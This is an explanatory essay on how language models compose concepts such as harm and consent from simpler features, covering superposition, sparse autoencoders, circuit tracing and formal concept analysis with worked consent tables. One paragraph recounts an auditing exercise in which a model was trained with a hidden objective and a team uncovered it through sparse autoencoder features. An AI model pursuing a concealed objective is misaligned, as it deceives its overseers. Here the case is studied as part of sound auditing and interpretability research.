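# How language models compose concepts such as harm and consent from simpler features across layers

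## What it means for a model to build a concept from simpler features

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Some patterns of activity inside the network respond to simple properties of the text, such as a word or an angry tone, while others respond to abstract ones, such as harm, fairness or consent. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour through its internal workings, studies how the abstract patterns arise from the simple ones. It can draw on order theory, a branch of mathematics that can arrange concepts by the cases they cover, and on circuit tracing, which follows how activity in one part of a network causes activity in another.

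The question of how networks build concepts from simpler features is older than language models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Geoffrey Hinton had shown by 1986 that networks can spread a concept over many units, and Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) later traced the connections inside InceptionV1, an image model. It described a car detector that drew on detectors for wheels and windows, and small circuits that computed AND, OR and XOR over visual features. Researchers soon applied the same approach to language models.

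### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token's vector, as it passes through the layers, as a residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and all the layer outputs so far. Later layers can therefore use what an early layer added, unless a layer in between cancels it.

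Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens by reading from the residual stream at one token and writing to it at another. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one token at a time. It takes weighted sums of the numbers in the stream, adds a fixed offset to each, suppresses the negative results, and writes a weighted mix of what remains back to the stream.

The suppression step matters a great deal for building concepts, because adding alone cannot produce a sharp "only if all of these". Suppose the stream at some token carries three numbers, each 0 or 1, for whether a text describes someone agreeing, being informed, and being free of pressure. A single MLP neuron could compute

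$$\text{ReLU}(\text{agreement} + \text{information} + \text{freedom} - 2),$$

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The neuron is active only when all three numbers are 1. Attention would have to do its part first, since a text may mention the signature in one sentence and the explanation of the risks three sentences earlier.

### Features, and how a model fits so many in

Real models do not keep agreement in a slot of its own. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. MLP neurons can't be rotated this way, but many respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They point out that if a neuron with five meanings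 feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

So researchers look for directions instead. A feature, in this usage, is a direction or learned unit in a model's activations that responds to one recognisable property of the input. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store features by adding such directions together. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, break it into three assumptions: each feature has a one-dimensional direction, the activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions, and only a few weights differ from zero on any one input. In symbols,

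$$x = \sum_i f_i\, a_i,$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $a_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ its strength. Only the last step, from features to activations, has to be linear. Whether a text describes consent is a very nonlinear function of its words. Researchers also disagree about the hypothesis itself: *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that some take it to mean only one-dimensional directions, while others require that features add and scale as vectors do.

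A vector space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, and a model needs far more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, and with most features active most of the time, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones in directions that were no longer all at right angles. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active together, and a ReLU can filter out small amounts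 of interference. A purely linear network, which lacks that filter, never stored extra features in this way.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how far the trick goes. They separate two claims that earlier writers had often treated as one. Linear representation means that features add up as in the formula above. Linear accessibility means that a simple weighted sum, with its own probe vector $b_i$, can read feature $i$ back out. The reading comes to

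$$b_i \cdot x = \sum_j f_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j),$$

so every active feature $j$ whose direction overlaps with the probe for $i$ contaminates the result. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, then on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions suffice to keep the contamination small, and Garg and colleagues proved that a model cannot do much better. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Having more of them active at once is costly: twice as many takes roughly four times the dimensions. Their result also means that the direction which writes a feature and the direction which best detects it can differ, so "the" direction for harm may be two directions.

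A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for recovering these directions from a trained model. It is a separate small network, and researchers train it on activation vectors that they have collected by running the model on a large body of text. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give its standard form, which has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

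$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $f$ of feature strengths, most of them zero. The decoder approximates $x$ by adding up one direction per active feature. In the loss, the first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector, and the second is a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild $x$ accurately without separating it into distinct features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two terms. A higher value gives fewer and more distinct active features but a less accurate copy of $x$. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features on each input.

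Someone then has to name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Researchers have used the method at large scale. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats that number as direct evidence of superposition. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

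The resulting list of parts is less reliable than the labels suggest, because two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn different features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 picked at random. The paper traces this to a handful of enormous activation values, which put nearly all of the variance along one direction that each run rebuilds from a different set of features. Removing that direction before training raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% across the affected models, so the worst of the problem looks fixable. Even then, only 44–68% of features in the whole dictionary recurred. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*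 (2026) found that the unstable features carry little of the signal and, as a group, span much the same space from run to run. For harm or consent, this suggests that a group of related features is safer evidence than any single one.

### Three meanings of "composed of"

With features in hand, the phrase "the model composes harm from simpler features" can still mean at least three things.

Building a concept from simpler ones can mean inclusion, where every case of one concept is also a case of another, as every threat is a harm. It can also mean conjunction, where a concept applies exactly when several others apply together. On a simple account, consent is agreement plus information plus freedom from pressure. Published definitions also combine several conditions, though the conditions differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* requires consent to be informed, voluntary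 and given by someone with the capacity to decide. European data-protection law, as IDPC's *Conditions for Valid Consent* summarises it for Malta, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

Inclusion and conjunction both concern which cases fall under which concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this exact by treating a concept as a set of inputs. A feature in a ReLU SAE is active on a half-space, which is all the points on one side of a flat boundary, and several features are all active only where their half-spaces intersect. A concept lattice, an ordered structure built from a table of cases and their attributes, organises relations such as inclusion and conjunction.

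Causal production is a different sort of claim, namely that activity in feature A makes feature B active. Circuits describe links of this kind. Testing for one requires an intervention, because listing cases can't settle whether A causes B. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened, while those for naming a capital stayed largely the same. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

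None of the three relations guarantees another, as the consent neuron from earlier shows. Suppose that on every record in a test set, a model's consent feature is active exactly when its features for agreement, information and freedom are all active. The consent feature is then a conjunction of the other three on that test set. This does not make every case of agreement a case of consent, since a patient who signs under threat has agreed without consenting, although every case of consent is a case of agreement. Nor does it show that the three features produce the consent feature, which might instead respond to the closing sentence of a standard hospital form that happened to appear in this test set whenever the other three conditions held.

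Suppose the model also has a feature for consent to surgery, which is active only on records where the consent feature is active too. This relation is inclusion, but it doesn't mean that consent is made of surgery plus something else. If the surgery feature is in a later layer than the consent feature, it cannot have produced the consent feature, because within one pass through the model, layers can influence only the layers after them.

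Finally, if the three features do feed the neuron but its offset changes from −2 to −1, any two of them are enough to activate it. Agreement still helps produce the consent feature, as an intervention would confirm. But the neuron no longer computes a conjunction, because an uninformed "yes" can now activate it. There is no inclusion either, because agreement alone doesn't activate it.

The penalty on activity in SAE training can distort inclusion and conjunction among the learned features. India is in Asia, so a feature for Asia ought to be active whenever one for India is. But two active features incur a larger penalty than one, so the SAE may learn an India feature that also represents Asia, leaving the Asia feature inactive on India. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) uses this example to illustrate feature absorption. The penalty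 can also merge a conjunction into a single feature. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a "red triangle" feature that replaces separate ones for "red" and "triangle". A missing inclusion among SAE features may therefore be an artefact of the SAE, and a consent feature with no visible parts may combine parts that the SAE did not represent separately.

### Why an auditor looks at the parts

An auditor here is someone who checks whether a model will treat a concept such as harm or consent acceptably once people rely on it. Marking the model's answers to many cases may not settle this, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. For example, one model used in a hospital might recognise consent from agreement, information and freedom, and another from the last sentence of the standard form. They give identical answers on ordinary records, because staff who use the form also explain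 the procedure and apply no pressure. But the second model would wrongly find consent when a patient signs the form because a relative has threatened her, and wrongly find none when a patient who cannot write agrees aloud after a long talk with the surgeon.

Zhang and colleagues make the same point geometrically. A set of features can perfectly separate a concept from everything else in the available data and still cover large regions where there are no data. Agreement on the test set doesn't constrain what happens in those regions. An auditor who knows the parts at least knows where to look. If the consent feature depends on a phrase from a form, the auditor can write a case that includes the phrase but not the explanation.

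A model can also use different routes to the same result at once. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it used both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. An auditor who suppresses one part of a concept and sees no change in the output therefore cannot conclude that the model never uses that part, because another route may have produced the same output.

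Some evidence suggests that examining a model's internals helps in practice. Li and colleagues recount an exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged separate teams to find it. One team found it quickly by looking for SAE features that were active when the model behaved in worrying ways, then reading the training examples on which the same features were active. The team needed a feature that led them to the right documents, but an audit of harm or consent also has to establish what makes the feature active.

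## How formal concept analysis turns a table into a lattice

Formal concept analysis takes a table of cases and their properties and derives every concept that the properties can define, and the order among those concepts. It began with Rudolf Wille's *Restructuring Lattice Theory* (1982, reprinted 2009). A lattice is an ordered structure in which any two elements have a lowest element above both and a highest element below both. Wille complained that lattice theorists reached many results by "elaborate mental gymnastics" while the subject lost contact with its surroundings, and he wanted to interpret lattice theory as concretely as possible. Bernhard Ganter, a member of Wille's research group, helped develop the mathematics. Their textbook, published in German in 1996 and in English in 1999, is the standard reference, and the bookseller Akademika says it has been cited more than 10,000 times.

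### The table and its two operators

Formal concept analysis starts with a formal context, a triple $(G, M, I)$. $G$ is a set of objects, $M$ is a set of attributes, and $I$ is the set of pairs $(g, m)$ for which object $g$ has attribute $m$. $G$ and $M$ stand for the German *Gegenstände* (objects) and *Merkmale* (attributes). In practice, a formal context is a table with a cross wherever the row's object has the column's attribute.

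Here is one with five scenarios as objects and four attributes. "Injury" covers any physical wound, including a surgeon's cut.

| Scenario | agreed (a) | informed (i) | free of pressure (f) | injury (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Surgery, with an informed and free agreement | × | × | × | × |
| 2. Surgery, agreed to without being told the risks | × | | × | × |
| 3. Surgery, agreed to under threat | × | × | | × |
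| 4. Haircut | × | × | × | |
| 5. Assault | | | | × |

Two derivation operators, both written with a prime, translate between rows and columns. For a set of objects $X$ and a set of attributes $Y$,

$$X' = \{m \in M : \text{every } g \in X \text{ has } m\}$$

$$Y' = \{g \in G : g \text{ has every } m \in Y\}.$$

$X'$ is the set of attributes that all the objects in $X$ share, and $Y'$ is the set of objects that have every attribute in $Y$. The two defective surgeries, scenarios 2 and 3, share agreement and injury, so $\{2,3\}' = \{a,p\}$. Three scenarios have both attributes, so $\{a,p\}' = \{1,2,3\}$. Applying the operation twice has added scenario 1, the properly consented surgery, because the attributes shared by the two defective surgeries don't exclude it.

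This round trip, $X''$, is the closure of $X$. It contains every object in $X$, and repeating it adds nothing because $X''' = X'$ (Wille, 2005, *Formal Concept Analysis as Mathematical Theory of Concepts and Concept Hierarchies*). A set is closed if it equals its own closure, so it contains every object that has all the attributes its members share. For example, $\{1,2,3\}$ is closed but $\{2,3\}$ isn't.

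A formal concept is a pair $(A, B)$ with $A' = B$ and $B' = A$. The set of objects $A$ is its extent, and the set of attributes $B$ is its intent. $B$ contains every attribute that all the objects in $A$ share, and $A$ contains every object that has all the attributes in $B$, so each set determines the other.

We can find all the formal concepts of a small table using only intersections. The columns give the closed sets $\{1,2,3,4\}$ for agreement, $\{1,3,4\}$ for information, $\{1,2,4\}$ for freedom from pressure and $\{1,2,3,5\}$ for injury. Intersecting these in every possible way, and adding the full set of scenarios for the description with no attributes, gives ten extents.

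| Extent | Intent | In words |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4,5} | (none) | any scenario |
| {1,2,3,4} | a | agreement |
| {1,2,3,5} | p | injury |
| {1,3,4} | a, i | informed agreement |
| {1,2,4} | a, f | agreement free of pressure |
| {1,2,3} | a, p | injury with agreement |
| {1,4} | a, i, f | valid consent |
| {1,3} | a, i, p | injury with informed agreement |
| {1,2} | a, f, p | injury with agreement free of pressure |
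| {1} | a, i, f, p | injury with valid consent |

### Order, meet and join

One formal concept lies below another if its extent is a subset of the other's. Its intent then contains the other's intent, because a more specific concept has fewer cases and more attributes. Valid consent lies below informed agreement, since $\{1,4\}$ is contained in $\{1,3,4\}$ and, equivalently, $\{a,i,f\}$ contains $\{a,i\}$. A table's formal concepts, ordered this way, form its concept lattice.

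The meet of two concepts is the most general concept below both, and the join is the most specific concept above both. Wille gives a formula for each:

$$(A_1,B_1) \wedge (A_2,B_2) = \big(A_1 \cap A_2,\; (B_1 \cup B_2)''\big)$$

$$(A_1,B_1) \vee (A_2,B_2) = \big((A_1 \cup A_2)'',\; B_1 \cap B_2\big)$$

The meet of informed agreement and agreement free of pressure has the extent $\{1,3,4\} \cap \{1,2,4\} = \{1,4\}$. Its intent is the closure of $\{a,i\} \cup \{a,f\}$, which is $\{a,i,f\}$. This meet is the concept of valid consent, so it corresponds exactly to the conjunctive account of consent from the previous section. The join of the same two concepts has the extent $\{1,2,3,4\}$ and the intent $\{a\}$, which is plain agreement.

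Only a join can bring in cases that neither concept covered, even though the two formulas look symmetrical. The extent of a meet is the intersection of the two extents, while a join takes their union and then closes it, which may add cases. In this table closing never adds any, though a sixth scenario will change that.

Wille recommends drawing a lattice as a diagram with a small circle for each concept and lines between neighbours in the order. Each attribute's name goes on the most general concept that has it, and each object's name on the most specific concept that covers it. In the consent lattice, the label "haircut" belongs on the circle for valid consent, because a haircut meets all three conditions of consent and has no other attributes. Following the lines downward from a concept and collecting the object names gives its extent, and following them upward and collecting the attribute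 names gives its intent.

### Implications, and how they depend on the sample

An implication $B \to C$ holds in a table if every object with all the attributes in $B$ also has all those in $C$, that is, if $B' \subseteq C'$. In the consent table, $\{1,3,4\} \subseteq \{1,2,3,4\}$, so $i \to a$ holds, meaning that everyone who was informed agreed. Likewise, $f \to a$ holds because everyone who was free of pressure agreed.

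Implications and concepts contain the same information about a table. *Rational Inference in Formal Concept Analysis* (2025) defines a set of attributes as satisfying $B \to C$ unless it contains all of $B$ but not all of $C$. The intents are exactly the sets that satisfy every implication valid in the table. Four attributes make sixteen possible sets, and six of them violate the implication from information to agreement or the one from freedom from pressure to agreement. The other ten are the intents of the table's ten formal concepts, so these two implications determine the entire list of intents.

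Neither implication is true of consent in general, however, because people who understand a proposal and face no pressure often decline it, and the table includes nobody who did. Adding scenario 6, an informed and free refusal of surgery with the attributes $\{i,f\}$, breaks both implications and raises the number of formal concepts from ten to thirteen. The new concepts have the intents $\{i\}$, $\{f\}$ and $\{i,f\}$, which the false implications had excluded. A join can also now include scenarios that belong to neither of the concepts being joined. For example, the join of "injury with agreement", with extent $\{1,2,3\}$, and "informed and free", with extent $\{1,4,6\}$, has an empty intent, so its extent is all six scenarios, including the assault, which belongs to neither concept.

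Attribute exploration addresses this weakness. As *Constructing a Knowledge Base for Gene Regulatory Dynamics* (2008) describes it, an algorithm presents an expert with implications that hold in the table, and the expert judges whether they hold in general. If the expert knows of a counterexample, it becomes a new row, so the procedure depends on the expert being able to think of the missing cases. With the refusal added, two weaker implications remain, $\{i,p\} \to a$ and $\{f,p\} \to a$: everyone who was injured after being informed had agreed, and so had everyone who was injured while free of pressure. An expert in medical law would reject both, because a surgeon might operate on the patient despite the refusal. Adding this case as scenario 7, with the attributes $\{i,f,p\}$, makes all sixteen sets of attributes intents and leaves no implications to check.

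Removing a row can damage the lattice as much. Without the haircut, the original table has only surgeries and an assault, and its lattice shrinks from ten concepts to five. Valid consent is no longer separate from injury with valid consent, because the only remaining case of it is a surgery. The implication $a \to p$, that everyone who agrees gets hurt, also now holds. An auditor who took every test case from hospital records and crime reports could easily end up with such a table.

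A stability index gives some warning of this. *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning* (Kwuida and Ignatov, 2021) describes such indices as measures of how well a concept survives the deletion of objects. A standard version is the fraction of subsets of a concept's extent whose members share exactly the concept's intent. For valid consent it is 2 out of 4, because the subset only has to include the haircut. For agreement it is only 2 out of 16, because the subset must include the uninformed surgery, the surgery under threat and the haircut, each of which rules out a different extra attribute. The index only measures the effect of deleting objects, so it can't show the effect of adding one that was missing from the table, such as the informed refusal.

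How much this matters depends on whether the rows cover every combination of attributes that can occur. One of Wille's examples is a table of seven triangles with attributes such as equilateral and right-angled. The seven triangles cover every possible combination of those attributes, so the table's implications are theorems of geometry, and adding more triangles would not change them. Another of his tables lists 22 words for bodies of water, and in it "artificial" implies "inland" and "constant". A single artificial pool that dries up every summer would break that implication. Tables about harm or consent are much more like the bodies of water, because nobody has an exhaustive list of the ways one person can wrong another.

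### A set of cases that no formal concept covers

Even when the rows are well chosen, some natural concepts are missing from the lattice. An auditor of harm would care about injury without valid consent, which covers the uninformed surgery (scenario 2), the surgery under threat (3) and the assault (5). The only attribute these share is injury ($p$). Since $\{p\}' = \{1,2,3,5\}$, the closure also includes scenario 1, the properly consented surgery, which is the case it is most important to exclude.

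Negation within the lattice has the same problem. Kwuida and Machida (2010), in *On the isomorphism problem of concept algebras*, describe Wille's "weak negation", which takes all the objects outside a concept's extent and closes that set. In the original table, the scenarios outside valid consent are again 2, 3 and 5. Their closure is $\{1,2,3,5\}$, so scenario 1, the consented surgery, falls under both valid consent and its weak negation. Once the table includes the refusal, the scenarios outside valid consent share no attribute, so the weak negation of valid consent covers every scenario.

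Adding a column for the absence of each attribute helps with some concepts, but not with injury without valid consent. Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, build tables from networks in this way, with one attribute for a neuron above a threshold and another for the same neuron at or below it. In our table, the set for valid consent without injury, which contains only the haircut, was not closed before but becomes closed with a column for "no injury". The set for injury without valid consent is still not closed, because its three scenarios have only injury in common. The uninformed surgery lacks information but not freedom, the surgery under threat lacks freedom but not information, and the assault lacks both along with agreement. Each way for consent to fail gives its own closed set, such as $\{2,5\}$ for injury without information. But every scenario in an extent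 must meet every condition on a single list, and "at least one condition is missing" cannot be written as such a list. Finer kinds of negation, such as those that *Formal Concept Analysis with Three Types of Negation* (2026) adds to the theory, would not give scenarios 2 and 3 a common defect either.

One could use several rules instead of a single concept. Kwuida and Ignatov describe the JSM-method, named after John Stuart Mill, which learns rules from positive and negative examples. A positive rule is a set of attributes that some positive examples have exactly in common and that no negative example has in full. Negative rules are the reverse. Suppose that scenarios 2, 3 and 5 are the positive examples of injury without valid consent, that 1, 4 and 6 are the negative ones, and that the table has columns for absent attributes. The shortest positive rules are "injury and not informed" and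 "injury and not free of pressure", which together cover all three positive examples. The method also learns the negative rule "informed and free of pressure", because all three negative examples fit it and no positive example does. If a surgeon operates despite a patient's informed and free refusal, the negative rule applies and neither positive rule does, so the method wrongly classifies the operation as negative. It makes this error because no training example lacked only agreement.

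Another repair is to define a new attribute, "lacks at least one of agreement, information and freedom". Together with injury, it picks out exactly scenarios 2, 3 and 5. *On the Size of ∃-Generalized Concepts* (Kwuida, Kuitché and Temgoua, 2017) studies attributes of this "at least one of" kind, which researchers had introduced to try to shrink large lattices by merging columns. But in one family of tables, merging just two attributes raises the number of concepts from 1,537 to 2,048. A more basic problem for an auditor is having to know about the combination before adding a column for it.

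A single unit in a neural network needs no such column. Let each attribute be 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let the unit be active when

$$3p - a - i - f > 0.$$

Injury adds 3 to the score and each condition of consent subtracts 1, so only all three conditions together can cancel an injury. The assault scores 3, the uninformed surgery and the surgery under threat score 1 each, and the consented surgery scores 0. Scenarios without injury can never score above 0: the haircut scores −3 and the refusal −2. The operation on the unwilling patient, which the learned rules misclassified, scores 1. The unit correctly classifies all sixteen possible combinations of the four attributes. A ReLU neuron with these weights would also be more active for the assault than for the surgeries that lack one condition of consent, a difference of degree that a table of crosses cannot represent.

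The unit succeeds because it can weigh attributes against one another, while a formal concept can only require them. A threshold unit can also represent any intent of $k$ attributes by adding them up and activating when the sum exceeds $k-1$, as the consent neuron in the previous section did with three attributes. So on a yes/no table, single threshold units can pick out every extent in the lattice and also some sets that are not extents.

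However, Zhang and colleagues prove that one ReLU neuron can separate a concept from the remaining data only if the convex hulls of the two sets share no point. The convex hull is the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. Suppose we add an eighth scenario, a surgery that the patient agreed to under threat and without being told the risks. An auditor might want to pick out scenarios 2 and 3, the surgeries with exactly one defect in the agreement. The midpoint between those two is also the midpoint between the surgery with neither defect and the one with both, so the hulls share a point and no single neuron can separate them. At least among surgeries the patient agreed to, two neurons can do it if one is active when at most one defect is present, the other is active when at least one is present, and only cases that activate both count.

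The choice of columns can mislead someone studying a model. If the columns are agreement, information, freedom and injury, and the model has a feature that behaves like the threshold unit, the smallest formal concept that contains all of that feature's cases is "injury". A reader of the lattice would conclude that the feature treats surgery and assault alike, when it actually distinguishes them. Adding the feature as a column makes its set of cases closed, because every column's set of cases is an extent. But the new column only names the set and doesn't show how the feature relates to the conditions of consent.

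### Every table yields a lattice

Wille's Basic Theorem on Concept Lattices shows that the formal concepts of any table, whatever its subject, form a complete lattice, meaning that every collection of concepts, not only every pair, has a meet and a join. Meets exist because any intersection of extents is also an extent, containing exactly the objects that fit all the combined descriptions. The join of a collection is then the meet of all the concepts that lie above every member of it. There is always at least one such concept, the one that covers all objects. The theorem also shows the converse, that every complete lattice is, up to relabelling, the concept lattice of some table. One such table has the lattice's elements as both rows and columns, with a cross wherever the row's element is below or equal to the column's.

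Any table of crosses and blanks yields a complete lattice, even one filled in by coin tosses, so obtaining a lattice from a model's activations is no evidence about the model. The first theorem in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) derives a complete lattice from thresholded directions in a model's embeddings, but the proof also holds for directions chosen at random. Evidence has to come from which concepts and implications appear, and from whether they would also have appeared in a table without the structure in question.

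A large or intricate lattice isn't evidence either. A table has at most

$$2^{\min(|G|,\,|M|)}$$

formal concepts, because there are $2^{|G|}$ sets of objects and $2^{|M|}$ sets of attributes, and each extent pairs with exactly one intent. For the consent table with four attributes the ceiling is 16, and scenario 7 reaches it. A table reaches this ceiling whenever it has, for every attribute, a row that lacks only that attribute. Here the operation despite refusal lacks only agreement, the uninformed surgery only information, the surgery under threat only freedom, and the haircut only injury. Mathematicians call this pattern a contranominal scale.

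The number of concepts can grow quickly well before that point. Kwuida and colleagues show that adding one attribute can at most double the number of concepts, and by symmetry the same holds for adding one object. Adding the haircut doubled the lattice from five concepts to ten. At the other extreme, a table with a cross in every cell has a single concept. With a hundred texts and several thousand model features, the maximum number of concepts is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

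Real tables can have far fewer concepts than the maximum, but random tables tend to have many. In *On formal concepts of random formal contexts*, Sakurai (2021) considered tables in which each of $n$ items becomes an object or an attribute with equal probability, and each cell gets a cross with probability one half. For large enough $n$, the average number of concepts exceeds $n^{\log n}$, which eventually outgrows every fixed power of $n$. Even counting the concepts of a given table is #P-complete, a result that Sakurai credits to Kuznetsov. This means it is among the hardest problems in the counting class #P, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it.

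Felde and Hanika (2018), in *Formal Context Generation using Dirichlet Distributions*, generated 5,000 random tables with ten attributes each. For each table, they randomly chose the number of rows, from 10 to 1,024, and the probability of a cross, then used that probability to decide whether each cell got one. In 1,714 of the tables, over a third, the lattice had 1,024 concepts, the most that ten attributes allow. A reader who didn't know that such a lattice came from random data might well take it for a rich conceptual scheme.

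Felde and Hanika propose using random tables as null models, which are standard in ecology and graph theory for judging whether a pattern is meaningful. Researchers randomise the data while preserving some chosen properties, such as how many attributes each object has, and check whether the pattern persists. The result depends heavily on how the data are randomised. In tables filled by coin tosses, researchers had noticed that the number of concepts seemed to follow a curve when plotted against the size of a certain minimal set of implications, but a later study found that the coin-toss method most likely produced the curve. When every cell has the same probability of getting a cross, most rows end up with similar numbers of crosses. This method will almost never produce a ten-attribute table in which every object has either two attributes or seven. If a model's features followed that pattern,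 a comparison with coin-toss tables could make the resulting lattice look meaningful when only the row counts were unusual.

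## Reading a concept lattice from model embeddings

Formal concept analysis works on a table of crosses and blanks, but a network's activations are continuous numbers. To derive a concept lattice from a network, researchers have to choose the objects, the attributes, and the threshold at which an activation counts as a cross. The attributes can be the network's own neurons or learned features, or properties such as "can fly" that people pick in advance. Properties picked in advance are easier to test, because researchers can label the objects separately and check whether the activations reproduce the labels.

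### From recorded neurons to filled-in blanks

Researchers first built such a lattice from neurons in a monkey's brain. *Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis* (Endres and Földiák, 2008) used images as objects and neurons as attributes. The neurons came from a visual area with cells that respond to faces. For each neuron, a statistical procedure chose the threshold that made a yes/no response most informative about which image the monkey had seen. One table had 364 images and 13 neurons, and another had 600 images and 12 neurons. In the first table's lattice, general concepts with only three neurons in their intent covered human and cartoon faces, while the most specific concepts, with seven neurons, covered mostly single monkey faces. In the second table's lattice, one concept lay below both a "face" concept and a "roundish" concept, and its images belonged to both, as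 a meet requires.

As a control, Endres and Földiák also randomly reassigned the images to the recorded responses. This only renames the rows, so the shape of the lattice stays the same, but an observer who didn't know about the shuffle could no longer put labels such as "face" on the concepts. The evidence therefore came from which images were grouped together, not from the shape of the lattice.

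Hirth and Hanika measured how much information is lost by applying a threshold to the last hidden layer of image classifiers. For each of 100,000 test images, they found the class whose output weights were closest to the image's activations, and counted how often it matched the network's prediction. Converting both activations and weights from real numbers to yes/no values reduced the match rate from 99.9% to 0.0% for ResNet152V2, but only from 98.5% to 95.7% for EfficientNetB7.

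They attribute the failures to ReLU, which never gives a negative output and so has no natural threshold between "active" and "inactive". In smaller networks that they trained on photographs of fruit, they used tanh, whose outputs run from −1 to 1, and dividing those outputs at zero preserved 94–98% of the answers. Even in the networks where the match dropped to zero, every class had a distinct row in the table. A lattice can therefore look orderly when the table behind it has lost nearly everything about how the network classifies.

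Xiong and Staab (2025) applied the method to language in *From Tokens to Lattices*. They used BERT, a masked language model trained to fill in blanks in sentences, with templates such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___". They filled one blank and took the model's probability for each candidate in the other. They then combined the results from three templates, rescaled the logarithms to run from 0 to 1, and put a cross wherever the result exceeded a threshold.

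This worked better for some subjects than others. Xiong and Staab scored the underlying probabilities by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct answer, so a score of 1 means the correct answer always came first. The best score was 0.84 for regions and their official languages, but only about 0.21 for animals and 25 behaviours. They suspect that the facts about languages appeared more often in BERT's training data, since it included Wikipedia. The lattice of languages included a concept that has no everyday name, the regions where people speak both German and French, such as Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. These results come from BERT's outputs, so they show which sentences BERT rates as likely but reveal little about how it represents a region internally.

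### Attributes as half-spaces

Under Xiong's Lattice Representation Hypothesis, each attribute corresponds to a half-space in a model's embedding space, so a concept with several attributes corresponds to the region where their half-spaces overlap.

The objects are nouns from WordNet, a hand-built database that links each English noun to more general ones, such as "owl" to "bird". To get a noun's vector, Xiong runs each of its synonyms through the model, averages the last hidden state over the tokens, and then averages the results over the synonyms. So "German shepherd" and "alsatian" contribute to the same vector.

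For each attribute $m$, Xiong splits the nouns into those that have it and those that don't, and computes a direction

$$d_m = (\Sigma_+ + \Sigma_- + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average vectors of the two groups, $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ describe how each group spreads around its average, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The difference between the averages points from the nouns without the attribute toward those with it. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which the nouns vary a lot within each group. The threshold $\tau_m$ is halfway between the two groups' average scores along the resulting direction. This threshold is best only if the groups are equally common and equally spread out, so a higher one would usually work better for an attribute that few animals have.

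A noun with vector $v$ has the attribute if $v \cdot d_m \ge \tau_m$. A set of attributes $Y$ then defines the region

$$R(Y) = \{v : v \cdot d_m \ge \tau_m \text{ for every } m \in Y\}.$$

Adding "can hunt" to "has feathers" and "can fly" cuts the region down further, just as a longer intent gives a smaller extent.

Xiong also gives a soft version, in which a noun has an attribute with probability $\sigma(\alpha(v \cdot d_m - \tau_m))$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply it rises. But a lattice needs definite crosses, so Xiong places one wherever the probability is at least some level $\delta$. A little algebra turns this back into an ordinary threshold:

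$$v \cdot d_m \ge \tau_m + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

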